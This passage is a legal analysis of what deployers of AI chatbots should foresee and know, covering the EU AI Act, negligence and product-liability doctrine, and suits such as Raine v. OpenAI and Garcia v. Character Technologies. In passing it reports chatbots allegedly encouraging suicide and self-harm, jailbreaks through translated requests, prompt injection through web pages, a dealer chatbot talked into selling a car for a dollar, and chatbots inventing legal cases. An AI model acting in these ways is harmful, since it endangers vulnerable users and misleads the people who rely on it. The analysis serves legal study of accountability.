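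These high-risk duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Other parts of the Act already apply. Its bans on certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them serious harm, took effect in February 2025. Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and since August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. The 2026 amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such images, so stating a harmless purpose does not exempt a provider.

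Elsewhere the Act starts from the provider's intended purpose, which is hard to identify when the provider offers help with almost anything. If OpenAI's marketing fixes the intended purpose of ChatGPT, then homework, refunds and recipes are all intended uses, and hardly any use counts as misuse except what OpenAI forbids. If an intended purpose has to be specific, ChatGPT has none, and it may not be classed as high-risk even though people use it for purposes on the high-risk list. The provider also writes the documents that determine the intended purpose, so it can influence the result by disclaiming sensitive uses. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related criticism that the Act depends on defining a system's limits at deployment and on its risks then staying fairly stable, neither of which is true of agents.

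Article 25 addresses part of the problem by placing all of a provider's duties on a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. If a recruitment firm buys an ordinary chat assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, for example, it is working in employment, one of the Act's eight high-risk areas. Once the postponed rules apply, the firm will have to assess risks, write technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act. Because the firm knows its applicants but not how the developer trained the model, the original provider must supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can put that prohibition in its terms and leave the recruiter with duties it has no practical way to perform, in which case the recruiter would do better to buy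 a different system.

Article 25 does not cover a private user who changes a system's purpose. Under the Act, someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional ends is not a deployer, so a patient who asks a chatbot how to stop taking a medicine takes on no responsibilities, and the provider gains no new duties. Neither negligence law nor the EU's revised Product Liability Directive depends on the provider's documentation in this way. Under the Directive, courts consider reasonably foreseeable use, and in a negligence case a jury can ask what a sensible company would have expected people to do with its system.

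### What the deployer of an open assistant should expect

No court has yet listed the contexts that the deployer of a general assistant must foresee, but there is good public evidence for six, much of it from the companies themselves.

Children are the clearest example of foreseeable users. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers used AI chatbots and that about three in ten did so every day. OpenAI's terms accept users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until 18, and the company has built parental controls, so it cannot claim that teenage use is unforeseeable. A deployer that bans children in its terms but never checks anyone's age can hardly make that claim either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October 2026. Among many other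 complaints, the states object that OpenAI's 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app gave a false impression of safety.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent shows that use by people in crisis is foreseeable. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a July 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions. But some people who are harmed show no earlier sign of illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. He died by suicide. OpenAI cannot point to an earlier illness in his case, but it can argue that it had no prior sign he was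 at risk. His family will have to rely on his age and the conversations to show that the harm was foreseeable.

Very long conversations are also foreseeable. In August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued it, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

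Deployers can easily predict that people will rely on chatbots for medical answers. When OpenAI launched a health service inside ChatGPT in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT health questions each week. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Reliance on legal answers is as easy to predict, because lawyers have been submitting cases invented by chatbots to courts since at least 2023. But bad legal advice usually causes financial loss, and negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship.

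A worldwide deployer must also expect users to write in languages that the developer hardly tested. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with under 1% in English. That figure is too old to describe current models, but it alerted the industry to the weakness. How much testing a company owes the speakers of a small language is a question of breach. The Hand formula weighs against extensive testing for them, an uncomfortable result, because a safeguard with a high fixed cost would protect few people.

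Agents that act on outside websites can harm people who never chose to use an agent. An agent that fills in forms or buys things reads pages that strangers wrote, and some of those pages contain hidden instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, will probably never be fully solved. Users can mislead agents too. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. At The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial and did not fall on strangers, but the experiment was public. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' complaints also cover agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Since January 2026, defendants in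 California have been unable to plead that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

If a court sorts uses by subject, it will struggle to name one that the deployer of a general-purpose assistant could not have expected. A use as unforeseeable as climbing the back of the chair would have to involve very odd circumstances. Most cases will therefore depend on whether the deployer took reasonable precautions for a use it plainly anticipated, and on what caused the injury.

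### Whether a ban helps the deployer

A usage policy lists what a deployer forbids users to do. OpenAI's policy forbids using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. In October 2025 the company also banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

A ban on a use weakens a company's claim that it could not have foreseen that use, because people do not usually prohibit things that have never occurred to them. A rule against self-harm suggests that OpenAI expected some users to raise the subject, much as the detectives on the train in *Brauer* showed that the railway expected thieves. But the rule proves only that the company foresaw the general category, and a long list copied from a competitor proves less than a specific rule. Plaintiffs should not overstate this evidence, because courts that treated a policy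 as a confession would penalise companies for thinking ahead. OpenAI would also gain little by deleting the rule, since its own statistics show that it could foresee users raising the subject.

The policy is also a precaution, and its value depends on how much harm it prevents. It costs almost nothing, but a 16-year-old in despair is unlikely to read it and even less likely to obey it. The company prevents much more harm if its system refuses the request or passes the conversation to a trained person. An unenforced ban looks even worse when the company's marketing encourages something very similar. OpenAI, for example, invites people to ask about their health but forbids tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement. It can defend this by distinguishing general information from treatment, but a patient may not notice when a conversation moves from one to the other.

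OpenAI can also rely on the policy as part of its contract with the user. In many states a jury can reduce damages by the share of blame it assigns to the injured person, and breaking a clear rule may increase that share. But the contract does not bind strangers whom the user hurts, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. Megan Garcia, the mother in the Character.AI case, canceled her son's contract on his behalf.

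A developer's ban on a use deserves more weight between businesses. If a hospital uses a model for diagnosis against the developer's terms, a court could fairly leave responsibility with the hospital, unless the developer knew about the use and kept supplying the model. The hospital had lawyers to read the terms and doctors who understood the danger. The exception in Article 25 for providers that rule out high-risk use rests on much the same idea.

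### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents' complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, presents his death as the outcome of ordinary use. He started using ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework in September 2024 and began confiding in it about his anxiety that autumn. By April he was having more than 300 chats a day. His parents attribute his death to how OpenAI designed the system and say it was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with one that kept it in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. They also criticise OpenAI's testing of the model, GPT-4o. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more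 than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the most criticized passage, which lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes of Raine's death. According to Futurism, OpenAI said that Raine had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage, and that it forbids use for suicide or self-harm.

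OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to the company, he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

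Unforeseeable use is the weakest of these defences. OpenAI may not have meant it seriously, because defendants routinely list every defence they might need to avoid losing any they omit. If OpenAI does press it against the product claims, California's standard jury instruction on misuse would require the company to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. That would be hard to prove. A month before filing its answer, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and its system was evidently designed with such users in mind, since it told a boy more than 100 times to seek help.

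The 100 messages help OpenAI more on the question of care. A jury could see them as a working safeguard that Adam chose to ignore. His parents can answer that a system that detected the danger 100 times and kept discussing suicide was not protecting him. According to Futurism, they also say that he easily got round its safeguards. If so, OpenAI could have discovered this by testing how a determined teenager might bypass them.

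OpenAI's best argument is probably causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have chosen otherwise, but can be liable if its carelessness produced an impulse the person could not control. OpenAI may also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to send a suicidal young man to a professional. The Raines can distinguish *Nally* because they allege that ChatGPT gave practical help and encouragement, which nobody proved against the counsellors. Adam's history supports OpenAI's claim that he might have died even without ChatGPT, but it also places him among the users the company had most reason to protect.

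No jury has decided these questions. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's suit. Tech Justice Law expects its October suits, including the Habib family's, to join the same proceeding. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence.

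### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's Florida suit over Character.AI led to a ruling on foreseeability, though the judge had to assume her allegations were true. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using it in April 2023, at 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of them. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

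In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (M.D. Fla. 2025), Judge Anne Conway first considered whether the company had a special relationship with Garcia's son, Sewell. Florida law ordinarily imposes a duty to prevent suicide only on those who have taken custody or control of the person, such as a hospital with an inpatient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical control over Sewell, and the judge found no authority for her argument that control over the app was enough. The judge nonetheless found a duty under *McCain*, the Florida case about zones of risk, because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. She relied on Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew the dangers. Garcia had cited, for instance, concerns among Google staff that users would read too much meaning into a language model's text. Character.AI's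 founders had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot, which Google declined to release.

This reasoning could apply to almost any public assistant, because the conduct that created the risk was the release, not a particular remark to Sewell. But Character.AI was built for emotional role-play, and a lonely teenager's attachment to a character was close to the app's intended use. OpenAI can say its assistant is a different kind of product, but that difference helps OpenAI less as users confide in the assistant more.

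The judge was more cautious on other questions. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Garcia, announced a broader victory, including a finding that the output is not protected speech. The judge made no such finding. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that a flood of suits might destroy the AI industry.

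In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle before trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The settlements were still pending in mid-February, when Calvert's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) stressed how much remained undecided. The duty ruling is therefore one trial judge's view, which may persuade the California courts but does not bind them.

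### A bank's account helper

Character.AI also narrowed its service in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Other deployers offer a narrow service from the start. Suppose a bank buys a model to answer customers' questions about their own accounts. The assistant can read a customer's transactions and the bank's published rules, but it cannot browse the web or move money, and it ends a conversation after 30 messages.

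| Context | Open public assistant | Bank's account helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | Very many | Holders of youth accounts, whom the bank can identify |
| People in crisis | Large numbers every week | Some, often with money troubles |
| Very long conversations | Common | None, because of the message limit |
| Medical or legal reliance | Constant | Rare, but customers will rely on financial answers |
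| Many languages | Most of the world's major languages and many small ones | Those its customers speak |
| Acting on outside websites | Routine, if it offers agents | None without web access |

The bank still has to guard against wrong answers about its own rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The bank should also expect some customers to be in despair. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, has found that people in problem debt are three times as likely as others to have thought about suicide in the past year. The bank does not need to offer counselling, but its helper should recognise an alarming message and pass the customer to trained staff.

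Labeling a chatbot for one narrow purpose does not make other uses unforeseeable. In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in California put a chatbot built on ChatGPT on its website, and visitors got it to write computer code and to agree to sell a car for one dollar. Any deployer should now expect people to talk a chatbot out of its instructions. Removing a chatbot's web access makes some uses impossible, whereas instructing it to discuss only bank accounts makes others less likely.

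Even with the best filter, the bank can foresee that some customers will ask medical questions, but the filter makes harm less likely. Suppose that two million customers use the helper each year and one in 1,000 asks it for medical advice. A written instruction that stops half of these 2,000 requests leaves 1,000 a year, and a separate filter that stops 98% leaves 40. After installing the filter, the bank could reasonably decide not to spend much more on medical safety, but it cannot know how well the filter works without testing it.

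California's companion chatbot law draws a comparable line by exempting bots used only for customer service. A bank whose chatbot will talk about anything may find it hard to claim that exemption.

Technical limits can also create dangers. If a customer writes that he wants to die, a bank's filter that rejects every message unrelated to banking might respond by reminding him to ask about his account. The bank chose the filter, so it should foresee that failure and test for it.

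The deployer of an open assistant cannot copy the bank without giving up its product, and negligence law would not require it to unless the dangers outweighed the benefits. It can still narrow parts of the service, for example by checking users' ages, asking for confirmation before an agent spends money, or limiting how long a teenager can talk to the assistant in one sitting. Once a competitor has adopted such a limit and stayed in business, a deployer will find it harder to convince a jury that the limit was impractical.

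## When published information counts as known

A deployer's ignorance of a competitor's safeguard, or of the danger it addresses, is rarely a complete defence. In most negligence cases the plaintiff only has to prove that the defendant "knew or should have known" of the risk, and "should have known" covers dangers that nobody at the company had noticed.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what the defendant in fact knew. Courts generally count what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, even if it never reaches the directors. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a defendant as knowing because a reasonable person in its position would have found it out. "Should have known" therefore requires more of a defendant than "reason to know", the test for negligent entrustment. K-Mart only had to draw the obvious conclusion from a customer's drunkenness,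 whereas a company that should have known of a danger may have had to read, ask questions or run tests to discover it.

Suppose a pharmacy chain buys a model and builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A mother types in her toddler's weight in pounds, and the chatbot treats the figure as kilograms and recommends more than twice the correct dose. Nobody at the chain knew the model made this mistake, but three months earlier the developer had described it deep inside a long system card, and a hospital pharmacist had written about it in a trade magazine. A court would have to decide whether the chain should have found either document.

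### The duty to keep up

The best-known American authority is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), an asbestos case decided by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969, and the dust gave him the diseases that killed him. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. By the mid-1930s, doctors universally accepted that asbestos dust was hazardous, and a 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers around New York found signs of lung disease in almost half of them. Throughout Borel's career, no manufacturer warned the insulation workers or tested its products' effects on them.

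The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict for Borel's widow. It held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so they must keep up with scientific discoveries, and courts presume that they have. They must also test their products in proportion to the danger, without waiting for others to "sound the hue and cry". The jury had based its award on strict liability, but the court applied the same standard of foresight as in negligence. The California Supreme Court later took a similar view in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), holding that even strict liability for a missing warning covers only risks the maker knew or could have known.

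An expert also has to read carefully. A 1945 survey of navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years or more to appear. The researchers had cautioned that their figures did not reflect long exposure. A deployer reassured by a good test result should likewise check whether the testers tried long conversations or only short ones.

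English judges apply a similar rule to employers. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a man whose work soaked his clothes in mineral oil died of scrotal cancer. His employer knew of the risk but had neither warned its workers nor arranged regular medical examinations. The judge held that an employer must keep "reasonably abreast" of developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it, and that one who knows more than average may have to do more than others.

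The UK Supreme Court applied this test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), which concerned claims by knitting workers with damaged hearing. An official code of 1972 had set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, although researchers knew that slightly lower levels would harm some people. By three votes to two, the court held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a consultation paper made a stricter European proposal widely known, and then had two years to act. Two companies that had understood the risk by 1983 were potentially liable from 1985. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concluded that the ruling effectively ended claims over noise between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to 1990.

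A deployer could use *Baker* to argue that it needed time to respond to a published warning. But the Court of Appeal had thought six to nine months was enough to hand out ear protectors, and a company that can change its chatbot overnight would struggle to justify a delay of close to two years. The UK Supreme Court also approved a distinction between being aware of a risk and having to take a particular step against it. So even if a deployer should have known of a danger, a court would still have to apply the Hand formula to decide whether it should have taken a particular precaution.

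### No judgment by hindsight

Courts judge a defendant by what it should have known when it acted. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered the case of two men who were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations in 1947. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A strong dye in the disinfectant would have revealed the leak, and some hospitals used one, but the anaesthetist had never heard of the precaution. The first published warning to British doctors about invisible cracks appeared in a 1951 textbook. Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the men lost because a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have appreciated the danger.

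What a company should have known about its chatbot is normally judged as of the day of the conversation, because the company decides every day to keep the service running. If the developer published its system card in March, the pharmacy chain might be careless for a wrong dose in July but not for the same mistake in January. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects plaintiffs to cite widely recognised risks, such as invented facts and overreliance, as evidence that harm of that type was foreseeable, and notes that what is foreseeable can change from one year to the next.

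Lawyers have already been through such a change. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often said they didn't know a chatbot could invent things. Guidance from the American Bar Association and several states has substantially weakened that excuse since 2024. The paper also argues that fabrication is foreseeable because one can calculate the point at which it begins, but the calculation uses a drastically simplified model with values the researchers assigned. The published guidance is much better evidence of what a lawyer should have known.

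### An industry's habits

The pharmacy chain cannot excuse itself simply by proving that other pharmacies do not read system cards either. In the Second Circuit's *The TJ Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs' masters missed the forecasts because their personal radios did not work and the owner had supplied none. Only one company routinely equipped its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the two tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

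In *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), the court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather forecasts. Those forecasts were free to anyone with a cheap receiver, and a developer's safety notices are usually free to anyone who signs up for them. A business that runs a medical chatbot and never signs up seems to be in much the same position as the tug owners.

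Courts consider an industry's usual practice. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), an English judge warned against blaming an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow", even where the complaint was that it had failed to seek out information. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand could more easily find tug owners negligent for not carrying radios, since radios were cheap and some tugs already had them. A deployer will have most trouble defending its ignorance where the information costs little to get and some competitors already use it.

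Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025) cite the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Their argument goes a little too far, because Hand decided only that an industry's habits do not excuse it, not that a voluntary standard binds anyone. A jury may still treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would do. A published standard can also protect those who follow it, as the 1972 noise code protected most of the knitting companies.

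### Europe's development-risk defence

European product law can treat a company as knowing far more than a reasonable person would read. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

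Member states have until 9 December to bring their laws into line, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by July 2026 and that twelve more states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had prepared drafts. Others may have finished since. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on its existing law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

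Under the development-risk defence in Article 11 of the Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test applies to the time when the company put the product on the market or the period when it kept control of it. A company that can still update its software keeps control under the Directive, so the host of a chatbot must keep up with discoveries made after the launch.

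The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), a 1997 case about the previous directive. The British statute protected a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this would let companies escape liability by meeting the normal standards of their industry. The Court dismissed the complaint because nothing suggested that British judges would read the statute that way. But it held that a manufacturer is judged against the most advanced knowledge that exists, whatever its industry usually does, provided that knowledge was accessible at the time.

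The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of an article that a researcher in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. The example is less convincing now that a search engine may find the article and a chatbot can translate it in seconds. The anaesthetist in *Roe* won although American publications had mentioned colouring the disinfectant, but a manufacturer relying on the European defence could hardly ignore American journals.

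The defence will probably not cover known dangers that nobody can detect in time. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued in England. The judge rejected the defence even for a period when hospitals could not tell which bags carried the virus, because doctors already knew that some did. If courts follow this reasoning under the new Directive, a chatbot company could not escape liability by proving that nobody could have predicted which answer would be wrong. The defence could still apply to a kind of failure that no researcher had described.

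Anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their own name on it also counts as a manufacturer under the Directive. The pharmacy chain may therefore be a manufacturer if it offers the chatbot in Europe under its own brand. It would then be held to what researchers anywhere in the world knew about the model, even though it did not train it. The defence may be unavailable in some member states, because the Directive allows them to exclude it in some circumstances. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the old law.

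### How much each company must read

How much a company must read under negligence law depends on the company and the danger. A developer is in the position of the asbestos manufacturers, so it should follow research on its own models, examine the reports that outsiders send it, and run its own tests. Ramakrishnan writes on The ALI Adviser that society relies heavily on the developers of the most advanced models to discover those models' risks. That is a good reason to expect more of developers than of anyone else, since outsiders seldom have the same access.

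A large downstream deployer needs to understand only what bears on its own use of the model. The pharmacy chain should read whatever concerns medicines, children and units of measurement, but it can ignore research on computer worms. Suppose a specialist spends a few days reading the relevant parts of a system card and testing the chatbot on some children's doses, at a total cost of $3,000. If the chatbot answers two million questions a year, that comes to 0.15 cents a question, so the chain would have no serious excuse for skipping this work.

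A bicycle shop with a chatbot for opening hours and repair prices might have 2,000 conversations a year, and the same work would cost $1.50 per conversation. Nobody would expect the owner to do it. He should follow the supplier's instructions, try the chatbot himself and take complaints seriously. If the chatbot gives a parent a dangerous answer about a child's medicine, the better defendant is probably the supplier, because it sold small shops a chatbot that would answer anything.

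The owner is still responsible for what the chatbot tells customers about his own business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages.

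Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have compared it with the chatbot's answers, so the tribunal did not need to ask what the airline had read about chatbots. A bicycle shop can make the same check. The tribunal decides small claims and its rulings do not bind any court, but another judge would probably find this part of its reasoning easy to accept.

### Who in the chain should foresee what

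When several companies contribute to a service, each can say that another was better placed to see the danger. In *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025), Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor apply ideas from safety engineering to this problem. Accidents in complicated systems often happen without any single broken part, because people and machines interact in ways that nobody has controlled. Fraser and Suzor would therefore look for fault in how each company managed the hazards of the whole system, without requiring anyone to have predicted the particular output. What a company should foresee then depends on its place in the supply chain and what it can control from there.

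In the pharmacy case, the developer should expect its model to confuse units sometimes, because it can test for that. The chain should expect many parents to give weights in pounds, because it knows its customers. Neither had to foresee the whole accident. The developer could have prevented it by training the model to ask about units, and the chain could have prevented it by adding a menu to the website.

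This approach makes it harder for companies to blame each other, but it could spread responsibility too widely, since almost everyone in a supply chain has some influence over the result. Courts would still have to ask which company had a worthwhile precaution available. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts then graph the interactions between people, companies and AI systems, and use the graph to divide the blame among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. The graph's accuracy would be limited by the companies' records of who told whom about a danger.

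### When a warning shifts responsibility

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, since the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the drug's dangers. Under the sophisticated user rule, a manufacturer does not have to warn trained people about dangers that their training should have covered. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued after breathing a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets very hot. California's Supreme Court rejected his claim because technicians like him should have known about the gas, whether or not he did.

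The same court applied a related rule to supply chains in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer that used it in pipes, and William Webb developed cancer after handling them. The court held that a supplier may leave it to a business customer to warn people further along the chain if the supplier meets two conditions. The supplier must have warned the customer adequately, or sold to one that already knew or should have known of the danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the customer to pass on the warning. Special Electric lost because there was no evidence that Johns-Manville, which knew a great deal about asbestos, knew how unusually dangerous this type was, and too little evidence that Special Electric had relied on it.

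A developer that wants to shift responsibility should therefore tell its customers about specific dangers. If the developer had emailed the chain's medical staff to warn them that the model confuses pounds with kilograms, and advised them to pass questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, most of the blame would fairly shift to the chain, which employs pharmacists and controls the chatbot. A paragraph deep inside a public system card would shift much less of the blame, and a general statement that the model can make mistakes would shift almost none.

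A good warning may not be enough if it never reaches anyone who can protect the user. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), which the court in *Borel* followed, a drug company sold a polio vaccine that gave the disease to about one person in a million. People received it at a mass clinic, where no doctor considered whether each of them should take it, so the company had to make sure the warning reached them. Users of a public chatbot are in a similar position because no expert reviews the answers before they read them.

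A warning to an employer may not be enough for its workers either. In *Jackson v. Coast Paint and Lacquer Company* (1974), a man was painting the inside of a railway tank car when the fumes caught fire and severely burned him. A federal appeals court held that the warning had to be adequate for the painters who used the paint, whatever their employers knew. Similarly, a notice to a hospital's purchasing department may not be adequate if the hospital's nurses rely on a chatbot.

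A warning also protects a developer less when the problem is easy to fix. If the developer could have corrected the confusion over units in an afternoon, a jury may find it careless for publishing a warning and leaving the model unchanged. A warning, like a ban on a use, also offers less protection if the developer knows that a customer is ignoring it. Under the stricter EU Directive, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, and its liability is not reduced because another company also contributed to the harm. The companies can, however, claim against each other afterwards.

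### Notice and truth

American judges generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. But a plaintiff may use the same statement to prove notice. Suppose another customer had emailed the chain in March to complain that the chatbot had confused pounds with kilograms. The mother could use the email to prove that the chain had a reason to check from March onwards. To prove that the chatbot had made the earlier mistake, she would need other evidence, such as the record of that conversation or an expert who had reproduced the error.

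The hearsay rule does not stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it, so the mother could use the system card to show both that the developer had notice of the defect and that the defect existed. Against the chain, which did not write the card, she could usually use it only to show notice. The judge can instruct jurors to keep the two purposes apart, though they may find this difficult, and can exclude a document if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. English civil courts usually admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it.

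An inaccurate document can still give notice. Even if the trade magazine blamed the wrong version of the model, a careful pharmacist who read the article would have tested the model on a few doses and found the problem. But if such a test would have found nothing, the chain's failure to read the article did not cause the child's injury.

### Four questions for any document

To decide whether a deployer should have known what a document contained, a court can ask whether the deployer could have found it, whether it was credible, whether it was specific to this use, and whether the deployer could have acted on it. For the pharmacy chain, the answers might be as follows.

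| Document | Could the chain find it? | Was it credible? | Was it specific to this use? | Could the chain have acted on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's system card | Yes, on the developer's website | Yes, the developer had tested the model | Yes, if it described the confusion over units | Yes |
| Pharmacist's magazine article | Yes, if its staff read the trade press | Fairly, though based on few examples | Yes | Yes, after a quick test |
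| Anonymous post on a web forum | Only by luck | Not on its own | Yes | Yes, by checking it |
| Notice that the model "can make mistakes" | Yes | Yes | No | Only with general precautions |

On the last question, a deployer's inability to retrain someone else's model excuses it only if retraining was the only remedy. Deployers often raise this defense, but the pharmacy chain could have made the chatbot ask for the unit, passed children's doses to a pharmacist, or switched the feature off until the developer repaired the model.

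## Evaluations and red-team reports as notice

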